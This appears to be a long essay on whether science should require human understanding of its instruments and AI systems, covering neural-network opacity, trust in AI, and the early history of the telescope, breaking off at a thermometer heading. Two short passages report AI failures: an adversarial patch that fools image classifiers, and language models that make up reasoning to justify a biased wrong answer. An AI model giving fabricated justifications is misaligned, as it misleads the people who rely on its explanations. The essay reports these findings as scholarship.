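# Must scientists understand their tools? Human comprehension as a condition on instruments and AI systems, and its cost to science

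## What it means to keep a scientific tool subordinate to human understanding

Scientists obtain most of their results with tools such as thermometers, telescopes, computer programs and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these tools give correct results that their users cannot explain. The comprehension requirement is the rule that science should not accept or use a tool's result until humans understand why it holds. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a rule protects science or only slows it. In a 2020 essay summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, its president David Krakauer argued that telescopes, lenses and mathematical models used to deepen human understanding, but that prediction and understanding have since diverged because the tools that now predict best often cannot be explained.

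In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, the computer scientist Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni (2026) ask the reader to imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a computer-checkable proof of a long-open conjecture, or the structure of a protein that nobody has yet imaged. It gives no explanations for its answers, and people may be unable to work them out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think that most people would use the answers and should. But in a world that relied on the oracle, no one could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle went away. These problems would arise even though every answer was correct.

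In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) described an oracle that would correctly predict the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They wrote that scientists would not be satisfied with it because they would also want to understand how it made its predictions. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) uses the word "oracle" for existing systems whose accurate predictions do not derive directly from any theory that people find intelligible.

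### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

Someone who has the oracle's answer knows that the vaccine works. She is trusting a reliable source, as a student does when he looks up the boiling point of ethanol in a handbook. Understanding is harder to pass from one person to another. Heidari and Mohseni, drawing on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, treat it as an achievement that requires the inquirer to grasp the matter herself.

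Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, say when it would fail, and extend it to new cases. Someone who has learned that a gas consists of moving molecules can explain that a sealed can bursts in a fire because the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder and more often. They can predict that cooling the can will lower the pressure. They can also say when the explanation fails, for instance when the gas gets cold enough to turn into a liquid.

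The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks built a theory of scientific understanding on abilities of this kind, and Krenn and colleagues present it as two criteria. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. The bursting can meets both criteria because nobody has to compute a pressure to see what will happen. Krenn and colleagues also imagine a case that fails them, in which someone discovers the best energy-storage material yet known. The discovery could revolutionise batteries, but it would not count as understanding if chemists could not use its principles in other contexts without a computer.

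Philosophers have not always counted understanding among the aims of science. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of explanation, called it a subjective, psychological by-product of scientific activity with no place in the philosophy of science. De Regt and Dieks's criteria partly answer him because they tie understanding to something others can observe. Colleagues can test whether a scientist judges a new case correctly.

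### Tools, validation and two grades of result

A tool is any instrument, program or AI system that scientists use to obtain results. Examples include a laboratory thermometer and the statistics package that fits a line through its readings. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) distinguishes AI that executes a well-defined task within boundaries set by researchers from AI that formulates hypotheses, designs experiments, analyses the results and proposes what to do next. He regards the first kind as an advanced instrument and the second as a participant in research. Both are tools under the broad definition used here.

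Validation means testing a tool's outputs against cases whose answers scientists know independently. *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to check a thermometer this way. The user packs small pieces of ice and purified water into an insulated container and immerses the probe 10 to 15 centimetres deep. The mixture is at almost exactly 0 °C, so any other reading is the thermometer's error. For measurements above 100 °C, NIST recommends a second check in the steam from boiling water. The user first has to correct the steam's expected temperature for altitude and air pressure. At 1,524 metres, under ordinary conditions, it is 94.89 °C.

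Both checks require knowledge about water, but not about what goes on inside the thermometer. They also cover only a limited range. For a device that has to work from −196 °C to 500 °C, NIST wants the ice check combined with past calibration records and regular recalibration. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls it a familiar point in the philosophy of experiment that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

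A verified result is one whose correctness scientists have checked by accepted methods, whether or not anyone can explain it. For Heidari and Mohseni, these methods are validation by the researchers who produced the result, independent replication, as when a second laboratory repeats a measurement and gets the same value, and formal verification, in which a program checks each step of a proof. None of them guarantees truth. Replication shows that a result is robust, and formal verification shows that a statement follows from its premises, provided that the mathematicians translated it correctly into the program's language and that the program is sound. An understood result is a verified result that members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest.

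Two common painkillers illustrate the difference. The review *Paracetamol* explains that ibuprofen and related drugs relieve pain mainly by blocking cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make certain pain-promoting chemicals. Pharmacologists can state and defend this mechanism. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is much harder to explain. Doctors first used it in 1887, according to *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, and its package insert still says that the precise mechanism "is not established". Researchers once suspected that a third form of cyclooxygenase was involved, but later studies largely failed to confirm that it matters in humans. *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management* points instead to several interlinked processes in the central nervous system. One involves AM404, a substance the body makes from the drug, mainly in the brain.

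So pharmacologists partly understand paracetamol, and understanding in general comes in degrees. Verification is not final either. *Paracetamol* calls the drug's pain relief only "supposedly well-established".

### Why nobody writes the inside of a neural network

A drug's action may be hard to understand partly because nobody designed the human body, but neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are hard to understand even though people build them. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), combines the products and passes a number on. The weights start out more or less random, so the outputs are useless at first. Developers then run an example through the network, such as a photograph labelled "cat", and measure how far the output is from the right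 answer. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over a vast number of examples produces a working system. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. No programmer wrote those detectors. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from the company that makes ChatGPT, explains that developers design the rules of training, and the specific behaviours emerge from it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, says that the strategies such a model learns are inscrutable to its developers.

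The developers have the complete list of weights, but it helps them less than one might expect, because each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and most units seem to do many different jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, adds that units activate in unpredictable patterns that do not correspond to human concepts. The researchers therefore trained small language models with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero. They could then fully trace how such a model picks the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. The model encodes which kind of mark opened the text, looks back past everything in between, and copies that kind to the end. This is a very simple behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

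A process is opaque when its users do not know or cannot follow its relevant steps. An opaque tool can still produce a result that people come to understand. If a neural network proposes a molecule that kills bacteria, a chemist may work out how the molecule kills them without ever learning why the network proposed it.

### Control, judgement and comprehension

A demand that AI stay subordinate to humans can mean at least three things:

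- Subordination of control: humans can stop, correct or replace the tool.
- Subordination of judgement: humans decide which questions the tool works on and what its results mean. Heidari and Mohseni call this human direction.
- Subordination of comprehension: the tool's results count only as far as humans understand them. The comprehension requirement expresses this as a rule.

A scientist can control a tool without understanding how it works. A biologist who keeps cell cultures at 37 °C may not know how her digital thermometer turns warmth into a number, yet the thermometer is fully under her control. If it fails a check in an ice bath, NIST advises her to look for mistakes in how she is using it, repeat the check, and then take it out of service for recalibration. She can do all of that, or buy another one. She also chose what to measure, and she decides whether half a degree matters.

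Even if a thermometer's user can't explain how it works, someone else can. Jeannot gives an example from chess in which nobody may be able to explain the tool's output. The best chess engines play better than any human, and even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine ranks one move above another in a complex position. Players trust the move because the engine wins. But they still choose which positions to analyse with it, and they can switch it off whenever they like.

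A solid-fuel rocket has the opposite combination. Its working is thoroughly explained, and NASA, the US space agency, sets it out in a beginner's guide. Fuel and oxidiser sit mixed together in a solid cylinder with a hole through it. After ignition the surface of the hole burns, hot gas rushes out through a nozzle, and the rocket moves the other way. The thrust is

F = ṁ × Vₑ + (pₑ − p₀) × Aₑ

where ṁ is the mass of gas leaving per second, Vₑ is its speed at the exit, pₑ and p₀ are the pressures of the gas at the exit and of the surrounding air, and Aₑ is the area of the nozzle's exit. Designers know the process well enough to control how the thrust changes during the burn by choosing the shape of the hole. What they cannot do is turn the motor off. In a liquid-fuel rocket the operators can cut the flow of fuel, but solid propellant, once alight, burns until it has all gone, and the only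 way to stop the engine, as NASA notes, is to destroy its casing.

People can also lose judgement while keeping the other two. Suppose that a funding agency scores research proposals with a short published formula and always funds the highest-scoring ones. Anyone can follow the formula, and the agency could drop it tomorrow, but while it is in use, no person decides which questions get money. Plans for AI raise the same possibility in the laboratory. Jeannot describes the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025, as a plan for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) to form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and propose the next steps in automated loops.

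In the world of the oracle, people would keep judgement, since someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. They would have lost comprehension, and they would have only partial control, since they could stop asking but could hardly repair the oracle or build a new one. People can stop a machine without understanding it, but they often need some understanding to correct it, so the three kinds of subordination are distinct but not entirely independent.

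### Three strengths of the comprehension requirement

Under the strictest form of the requirement, scientists could not accept a result until they understood it. A theorem whose proof only a computer had checked would remain a conjecture until mathematicians could say why it was true. Textbooks could report that patients feel less pain after taking paracetamol, but they could not present the drug's pain relief as established science until pharmacologists had settled how it works. Scientists could still treat an unexplained result as a hint. A chemist could use an opaque model to decide where to look, as long as she could explain whatever she eventually claimed.

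A more lenient version lets scientists accept a result they don't yet understand, but forbids its practical use until they do. Journals would record the result as correct, but doctors would not prescribe based on it and engineers would not build on it. Pharmacies could not sell paracetamol, for example, because how it works is still not fully understood. Anyone who holds this version has to define practical use, and in particular say whether it includes a scientist basing a new argument on another's unexplained result.

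The mildest form of the requirement lets scientists use something immediately but obliges them to seek an understanding of it later. Heidari and Mohseni take this position on findings. They would let a treatment that has passed clinical trials go to patients while researchers try to find out why it works, provided that the scientific record labels it as not yet understood and that explaining it takes priority in later research. Without this obligation, understanding would not be a requirement at all. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* points out that the precise mechanism of many drugs is unknown, and concludes that knowing the mechanism is desirable but unnecessary for an effective treatment. Someone who accepts this and adds no obligation to seek an explanation has in effect decided that verification is enough.

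Heidari and Mohseni hold methods to a stricter standard than results. They say researchers should adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits their problem. This requires much less than a full explanation of the method. The biologist with the thermometer would presumably meet the standard if she knew its range, accuracy and response time, even if she knew nothing about its sensor.

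### Who has to understand

These rules all refer to humans without specifying which ones. On the strictest reading, everyone who uses a result must understand it, so every doctor who gave the oracle's vaccine would have to be able to explain why it works. Little science today meets that standard. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, as Heidari and Mohseni observe, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does.

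On another reading, it is enough that some specialist understands the tool. The doctor may then rely on an immunologist, as the biologist relies on whoever designed her thermometer. Heidari and Mohseni accept this dependence because a person still has the understanding, and others can question, contradict and hold that person to account.

Heidari and Mohseni define understanding as something the scientific community holds as a whole. Immunologists, virologists and chemists might each know part of the explanation of the vaccine, with no one knowing all of it, and together they could check it and argue about it. Someone must still hold each part, however. Heidari and Mohseni adopt the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that a group's understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything, and they require that those members be human. An AI system that could explain the vaccine would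 not meet the condition until people had learned the explanation from it. The community must also pass its understanding on to new members. If the last immunologist who can explain the vaccine retires without having taught anyone, the vaccine still works as well, but its effectiveness is once again a verified result that the community cannot explain.

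## Four ways a tool can exceed its users' understanding

A community can lose an explanation it once had, but for some tools nobody has found one yet, and for others it may be beyond anyone. People can fail to understand a tool or its results in four ways:

- Unknown principle: the tool works, but nobody knows how. Astronomers used the telescope before they had a full theory of how it formed images, and pharmacologists are still partly in this position with paracetamol.
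- Unexplained output: people understand the tool but cannot explain what it shows. A chemist with a well-tested thermometer may find that a mixture warms up when her theory predicts that it should cool.
- Too many steps: people understand each step of the process, but nobody could go through them all. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, is a well-known case.
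- Unfamiliar representations: the process works with patterns or quantities that match no concept people have, as often happens in neural networks.

Each calls for a different remedy. An unknown principle requires research on the tool, while an unexplained output usually requires research on the thing studied. If a process has too many steps, people can look for a shorter route to the same result. If the representations are unfamiliar, scientists must translate them into existing concepts or learn new ones.

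Something in the tool itself can also prevent users from explaining an output, even when they wrote every line of the code. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg as saying that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures. The paper finds the same problem in simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

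Companies also keep some algorithms secret, and many users lack the training to read code. Jenna Burrell, who studies algorithms in society, counts both as sources of opacity. But disclosure or training would remove them, so we can learn little from them about the limits of human understanding.

### Humphreys's two definitions

In a 2004 book the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that people cannot directly inspect or verify most of the steps in many computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, then separated a weaker and a stronger sense of "epistemically opaque", where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge:

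- A process is epistemically opaque to X at time t exactly when it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.
- It is essentially epistemically opaque to X exactly when X, by nature, could never know all of those elements.

Both definitions concern the process that produces an output, not the output. X is a person or any other agent that can know things. The circuit in a digital thermometer may be opaque to a biologist and transparent to the engineer who designed it. The time t matters because the biologist could study electronics, and the engineer could forget how her circuit works. The stronger definition omits t because it depends on what kind of being X is, which study can't change.

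Because the weaker definition includes the word "all", a single unknown element is enough to make a tool opaque, so nearly every tool is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it. Banning tools that are opaque in this sense would stop almost all scientific work. Humphreys leaves readers to define partial and full opacity if they want to.

He also leaves open which elements are relevant, because that depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification for the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an instrument's user has to know what happens between input and output. If it is enough for her to check a thermometer in an ice bath, then its circuit may not be a relevant element and the thermometer may not be opaque to her.

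Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had objected that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls this a fantasy, because people do not have unlimited time and a weather forecast that took a million years to calculate would come too late to predict the weather. His reply is convincing about science as people practise it, but it means that "by nature" in his definition covers limits of speed and lifespan as well as intelligence.

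The stronger definition is still relative to X, so a process could be essentially opaque to every human yet transparent to some other agent. Boge and Paul Grünke therefore added a third level, calling a process fundamentally opaque if no agent can know all its relevant elements.

### The anthropocentric predicament

Philosophers from Locke and Kant to Thomas Kuhn treated science as something humans do with their own senses and reasoning. Humphreys argues that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise" because machines are now better authorities than people on some questions. He distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science and humans still have to deal with it, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it and one can describe the science without considering human abilities.

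In the hybrid scenario, people face the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how to understand and judge scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Philosophers had long asked how humans can know the world from a human point of view, but they had in mind theories and diagrams made to suit people. In hybrid science, people must design representations that suit the machines as well. A weather program, for example, needs a grid of numbers rather than the map of fronts and rain that a forecaster wants.

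The comprehension requirement makes most sense in hybrid science, where people decide whether to accept a result. In fully automated science, nobody would do this unless the requirement itself brought people back in.

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss denied that simulations raise many new philosophical problems. They suggested that mathematicians might one day find new functions that solve a model's equations exactly, and said this would not change how the model relates to the world. Humphreys replied that it would, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Both sides still allow that some opacity comes from current methods and that better mathematics could remove it.

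### Representations that match no human concept

The simulations Humphreys had in mind in 2009 mostly used quantities that scientists had chosen, such as temperature and pressure. A neural network's internal representations come from training rather than from such choices. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) described opaque representations as having features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and asked whether some of them might remain permanently unknowable.

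Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys regarded such representations as implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are distributed because many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many. In an ordinary scientific model, by contrast, one variable usually stands for one thing.

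Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist helping to build a system that analyses brain scans may select features such as cortical thickness, the depth of the brain's outer layer. She can say what it is and why it might matter. If the network constructs its own features from the pixels, they may mean nothing to her, which makes it hard for her to notice when the network relies on the wrong thing. For instance, a network may sort images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in them. It would do very well on similar images, but its accuracy could collapse on images from elsewhere.

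Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic. He argues that whether opacity matters depends on the scientists' goal. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which parts of a model correspond to which genes or processes, and how these interact. According to Ratti, they cannot get this from the large models that perform best. But if they want to sort tumours into molecular classes, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without interpreting its internal features.

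He also points out that people still make most of the choices that shape a system, such as which data to use and how to measure performance. If missing a tumour would be worse than raising a false alarm, they can choose a measure that penalises misses more heavily. So scientists can keep much of their judgement after losing comprehension. But Ratti also sees a risk to judgement, because biologists who rely on these models may come to prefer questions about prediction and classification, which they can use the models to answer, to questions about mechanisms.

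### A calculator, a simulation, a chess engine and a hunch

Most people who press the square-root key on a pocket calculator do not know how it gets the answer. The process is opaque to them only in Humphreys's weaker sense. Anyone can learn a method that works on paper. To find the square root of 157, start with a guess such as 12. Dividing 157 by 12 gives about 13.083, and the average of the two numbers is about 12.542. Repeating the steps with 12.542 gives about 12.530, which multiplied by itself is very nearly 157. A user who doesn't want to learn the method can still check the calculator's answer by multiplying it by itself. None of the four cases applies, because engineers understand the calculator, the output has an explanation, and the steps are few enough to follow.

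A long simulation can exceed its users' understanding because of the number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a program that starts with the values of all the variables at one moment, uses them to calculate the values at the next, and repeats the process. To simulate a storm, scientists divide the air into a grid and update every part of it at short intervals. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the grid, so scientists replace them with simpler formulas, for example one that links average humidity to average cloudiness. As a result, even a specialist who could follow every calculation might be unable to give a physical reason for every number in the formulas.

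The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which the encyclopedia also describes, shows that a large number of steps need not prevent understanding. Members of two groups live on the squares of a chessboard, and anyone with too few neighbours from her own group moves to a free square. Schelling found that mixed boards became fully segregated even when the individuals had only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. The early versions were done by hand. If a computer ran the same rules for ten million individuals, the process would be opaque, because nobody could follow all the moves, but people could still explain the result. Each person who leaves takes a similar neighbour away from those who stay, so some of them then have too few and leave as well.

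Such an explanation depends on having the right concepts. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of tape without already having those concepts.

Physicists have relied on simulations without explanations of this kind. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to calculate things that are hard to calculate directly. Some of these were inscrutable in practice. The essay concludes that a neural network's inscrutability need not make it less useful for producing knowledge. The precedent applies better to tools with too many steps to follow than to tools whose representations nobody chose, because physicists knew what each step of a simulation was meant to do.

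A chess engine combines three of the four cases. It works through possible moves and successive replies, scores the positions it reaches, and selects the move that leads to the best score against strong replies. Nobody could go through all these positions. Programmers once wrote the scoring rules, with points for features such as a knight or an exposed king. In the strongest engines today, a neural network does the scoring, using representations unfamiliar to people. The engine's output is also unexplained, since a player can understand the general principle of the engine without knowing why it recommends a particular quiet rook move.

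A chess player may still find out why an engine's move is good by trying other moves and letting the engine refute them. She might discover that the rook guards a square that becomes important ten moves later, which is a reason she can use in other games. But the winning lines may have nothing in common except that they win. Then there may be no reason shorter than the lines themselves, even for a better mind to find. In that case, no one could meet a strict comprehension requirement, because the reason it calls for doesn't exist.

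A human expert's hunch can be as opaque as the engine's move. An experienced doctor may be sure that a patient is seriously ill before she can point to a symptom. She does not know which details convinced her, and she may be unable to find out. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that people who know more may find it harder to explain their insights.

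By Humphreys's definitions, then, human minds are opaque too. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, accepts this but denies that science treats a hunch as a justification. The doctor has to order a blood test, and her colleagues judge the diagnosis by the result. Historians likewise do not simply accept recollections as evidence, because they know how memory fails. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that AI's opacity is harmless when it supplies only an idea and scientists justify that idea independently. She is concerned about cases in which an opaque system's output is itself part of the justification.

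### Whether relying on AI differs from relying on a colleague

Scientists constantly use claims they have not checked and could not check. The philosopher John Hardwig started the modern discussion of this dependence in 1985. As Koskinen presents his argument, research teams divide the work so that no member can vouch for the whole result. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in the others replaces part of her own justification. In a later paper, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* argues that the idea of opacity is more than half a century old and connects it with the division of labour.

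Since scientists depended on one another in this way long before AI, it would be natural to conclude that an opaque AI system is just one more source they can't check. Koskinen rejects this conclusion. Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they can trust someone responsible for the work.
3. With an ordinary instrument, they can trust the people who designed it and understand it.
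4. With an essentially opaque AI system, nobody fully understands it, and the system cannot take responsibility.

She therefore concludes that existing accounts of trust in science do not cover AI. This conclusion depends largely on her definition of trust, which she distinguishes from reliance, following the philosopher Annette Baier. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but a scientist who trusts a colleague is betrayed if the colleague invents data. A person who crosses a bridge relies on the bridge and trusts its engineers. Such trust need not be blind, since scientists document their work, review one another's papers and train newcomers in common procedures.

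Koskinen illustrates the problem with an attack on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. The classifiers then labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it, and it is not entirely clear why. A user would notice an error this obvious but could miss a subtler one, and no designer understands the system well enough to assure her that it makes no such errors.

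In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) answers that AI poses no new problem of this kind. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that researchers need good evidence that the network is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy people who have tested it properly. They need not trust the network itself, or trust anyone to understand everything it picked up in training. On this view, people can answer for a tool because it has been properly tested, as laboratories already do for their thermometers, even if they don't understand how it works inside.

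*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Formanek, had already defended a similar view, computational reliabilism, on which tests and a good track record can justify relying on an opaque computation. Koskinen accepts that this describes how many scientists work, but she thinks it explains only why they rely on such systems and ignores who is responsible. Ortmann goes further by bringing the responsible people back in as evaluators. His answer is persuasive when the evaluators can compare many outputs with independently established answers. When they can't, as with a prediction about something nobody can yet measure, they can vouch for their tests but not for the new result.

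*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) questions whether scientists should need full transparency before they trust an AI system's outputs, since this may be more than they usually demand. Responsibility does not always require full understanding. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if they can't explain the dog's brain. If developers were responsible only for what they fully understood, they could escape blame by building systems that nobody understands. Koskinen replied to an earlier paper by Peters that there was still no satisfactory account. In a parallel dispute among philosophers of technology, *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron against Fan. Baron holds that a sound inductive record can justify trust in unexplainable AI, while Fan thinks that opacity rules it out.

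A colleague also differs from an AI system in that other scientists can question her. They can ask why she left out a sample, and she can show them her notebook, repeat the measurement or admit a mistake. If she lied, she may lose her job. They can question a language model too, but its answers may not describe what produced the result. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, cite experiments in which the researchers' input biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often made up reasoning to justify it. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of AI agents could overcome this problem.

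People also invent reasons after the fact, so being able to answer questions doesn't guarantee truth. The ability matters because others can check the answers and hold someone to them. Human evaluators can provide some of these answers for an AI system by publishing their tests and answering for how they ran them, but they cannot say why an untested output should be right. Duede argues that what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is philosophically new. This puts him closer to Koskinen than to Ortmann.

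Neither a good test record nor an honest evaluator supplies understanding. When a biologist relies on a chemist, the chemist usually holds the part of the explanation that the biologist lacks, but if both rely on an essentially opaque network, perhaps nobody holds it. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's predictions can still be scientific knowledge, because such knowledge belongs to the collective enterprise and no individual has to possess it. Heidari and Mohseni adopt the condition that understanding requires some human to hold each part of the explanation. The two views conflict unless scientists can collectively know that a protein has a certain shape before anyone understands why.

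## Instruments that were trusted before anyone could explain how they worked

Scientists accepted results from instruments no one could explain long before neural networks existed. Astronomers accepted that Jupiter had moons before anyone had published an adequate theory of the telescope. Physicists measured temperature while they still disagreed about what heat was, and naturalists used microscopes for two centuries before anyone worked out how the image forms. All three instruments had critics, some of whom were right.

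### The telescope

The earliest certain mention of a telescope dates from September 1608, when the spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey of Middelburg was about to show one to the Dutch government. Telescopes of this type had a convex lens, thicker in the middle, at the far end of a tube and a concave lens, thinner in the middle, next to the eye. Modern optics gives simple formulas for them:

length = F + f

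magnification = |F / f|

where F is the focal length of the convex lens (the distance at which it brings parallel rays together) and f is that of the concave lens, which counts as negative. Van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010), in *The origins of the telescope*, a collection of essays by historians, apply the formulas to an instrument that the Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta sketched in August 1609. It was about 36 centimetres long, so if it magnified four times, its lenses had focal lengths of 48 and −12 centimetres. Spectacle makers already sold such lenses, and anyone could put two of them in a tube without knowing the formulas.

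Galileo Galilei, then a professor of mathematics at Padua, built his first telescope in the summer of 1609. He later wrote that he had arrived at it through the science of refraction, the bending of light as it passes into and out of glass. The historian Mario Biagioli is sceptical of this. Galileo needed much trial and error to improve the instrument. By his own count he made 60 or 100 convex lenses, and he judged only a handful good enough to show what he had found in the sky. He also noticed that he saw objects more distinctly when he covered part of the lens.

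Galileo could test the telescope on places that people already knew and could visit to check what it showed. On 21 August 1609 he demonstrated it to a group of Venetian gentlemen from the bell tower of St Mark's. One of them, Antonio Priuli, recorded that they could see the front of a church in Padua, more than 30 kilometres away, and people walking in and out of a church on the island of Murano.

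Nobody could do that for the sky. On 7 January 1610, with a new telescope that magnified twenty times, Galileo saw three small stars close to Jupiter. Over the following nights they changed position but stayed near the planet, and he concluded that they were moving around it. On 13 January he saw a fourth. He published the discovery in March, and it caused a stir because, on the traditional view, everything in the heavens circled the Earth.

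Some scholars rejected the telescope. The philosopher Cesare Cremonini, Galileo's colleague at Padua, refused to look through it because he thought an optical instrument irrelevant to cosmology. Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuits' college in Rome, reportedly said that Galileo must have put Jupiter's moons into the telescope himself.

The most damaging episode was in Bologna on 24 and 25 April, when Galileo's rival Giovanni Antonio Magini invited guests to look for the moons. Galileo recorded two on the first night and all four on the second, but others saw none, or claimed they saw none. Magini called the moons an optical illusion. His assistant, Martin Horky, then went to Modena on his own initiative and had an attack on Galileo printed, according to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, a short biography from the science history museum in Florence. Horky also wrote to the astronomer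 Johannes Kepler. *Martin Horky vs Galileo*, a discussion forum post by lpetrich, reports his complaint that the telescope worked miracles on earthly objects but showed stars that did not exist. Horky was wrong about the moons, but his objection was serious, because a telescope that shows a church correctly may still add spots of light to a dark sky.

The guests' failure had more to do with how hard the telescope was to use, and a few minutes were not enough to learn. As van Helden and colleagues explain, a beginner saw the inside of the tube with a small round window at the end, and the image appeared only after he learned to look through the window. The field of view was narrower than the Moon and shifted when he moved his eye, and his pulse and breathing could shake the tube.

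Kepler, mathematician to the emperor in Prague, received Galileo's book on 8 April 1610 and replied in a letter dated 19 April, according to the introduction to *Kepler's Conversation with Galileo's Sidereal Messenger* (1965). The historian David Wootton notes in *Galileo's telescopes* that only Kepler had publicly supported Galileo by the summer, and that he had done so without a telescope good enough to show Jupiter's moons. In 1611 Kepler published observations that he and several friends had made with a telescope built by Galileo and owned by the Elector of Cologne. They saw mountains on the Moon and three of Jupiter's moons.

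These were new observers, but they used an instrument from the same maker. By December 1610 Clavius, a Jesuit in Rome, had also seen Jupiter's moons. He asked Galileo why his telescopes had such large lenses if most of the glass was covered, which suggests that Clavius and his Jesuit colleagues were used to telescopes of a different make. They also used an instrument that magnified thirty times to confirm Galileo's observation that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, as it should if it circles the Sun.

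The philosopher Paul Feyerabend held that Galileo lacked good grounds for trusting what the telescope showed in the heavens. Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book on the philosophy of experiment, summarises Feyerabend's conclusion as being that great science depends as much on propaganda as on reason, and that Galileo was a con man. Galileo had assumed that the laws of vision are the same in the heavens as on earth. He could not prove this by looking at churches and gondolas through the telescope, because many scholars at the time believed that the heavens consisted of a different kind of matter.

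Historians such as Beltrán Marí (2009), in *Galileo and the Telescope*, have replied that Galileo took the use of the telescope for granted, and that the problem was to tell the few good telescopes from the many faulty ones. Stars that astronomers already knew could help with this. When Galileo charted the belt and sword of Orion, he first drew the nine stars visible to the naked eye and then placed some eighty new ones among them. Astronomers could have rejected a telescope that doubled or displaced the nine familiar stars. A flaw in a lens also seems unlikely to produce four points of light that accompany Jupiter across the sky and keep changing places around it.

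Feyerabend's reading fits April 1610 better than December. In April, most people had only Galileo's word and tests of the telescope on objects on earth. By the end of the year, skilled observers who had no reason to flatter him had seen the same moons through other telescopes.

The explanation followed in 1611, when Kepler published the *Dioptrice*, a mathematical treatise on lenses. He used an approximate rule for refraction that worked for rays striking the glass at up to 30 degrees. From it he showed how a convex and a concave lens together enlarge an object, and why the concave lens has to sit very near the focus of the convex one. He also analysed an arrangement of two convex lenses, which nobody was using at the time. It gives a larger but upside-down image.

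By then the leading astronomers already accepted the moons, so the theory mattered more for designing telescopes than for trusting them. Astronomers had stopped making major discoveries with the concave-eyepiece telescope after about two years, because its narrow field limited how far it could magnify. In the 1640s they made new discoveries with telescopes that had two convex lenses. Antoni Malet, another contributor to the collection, suspects that it never occurred to Kepler to build one. Later makers did use Kepler's results. In 1660 Carlo Antonio Manzini of Bologna described a telescope with an extra convex lens. He could tell from two of Kepler's propositions that it would be shorter and magnify less, but he still had to find the right place for the eyepiece by trial and error.

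### The thermometer

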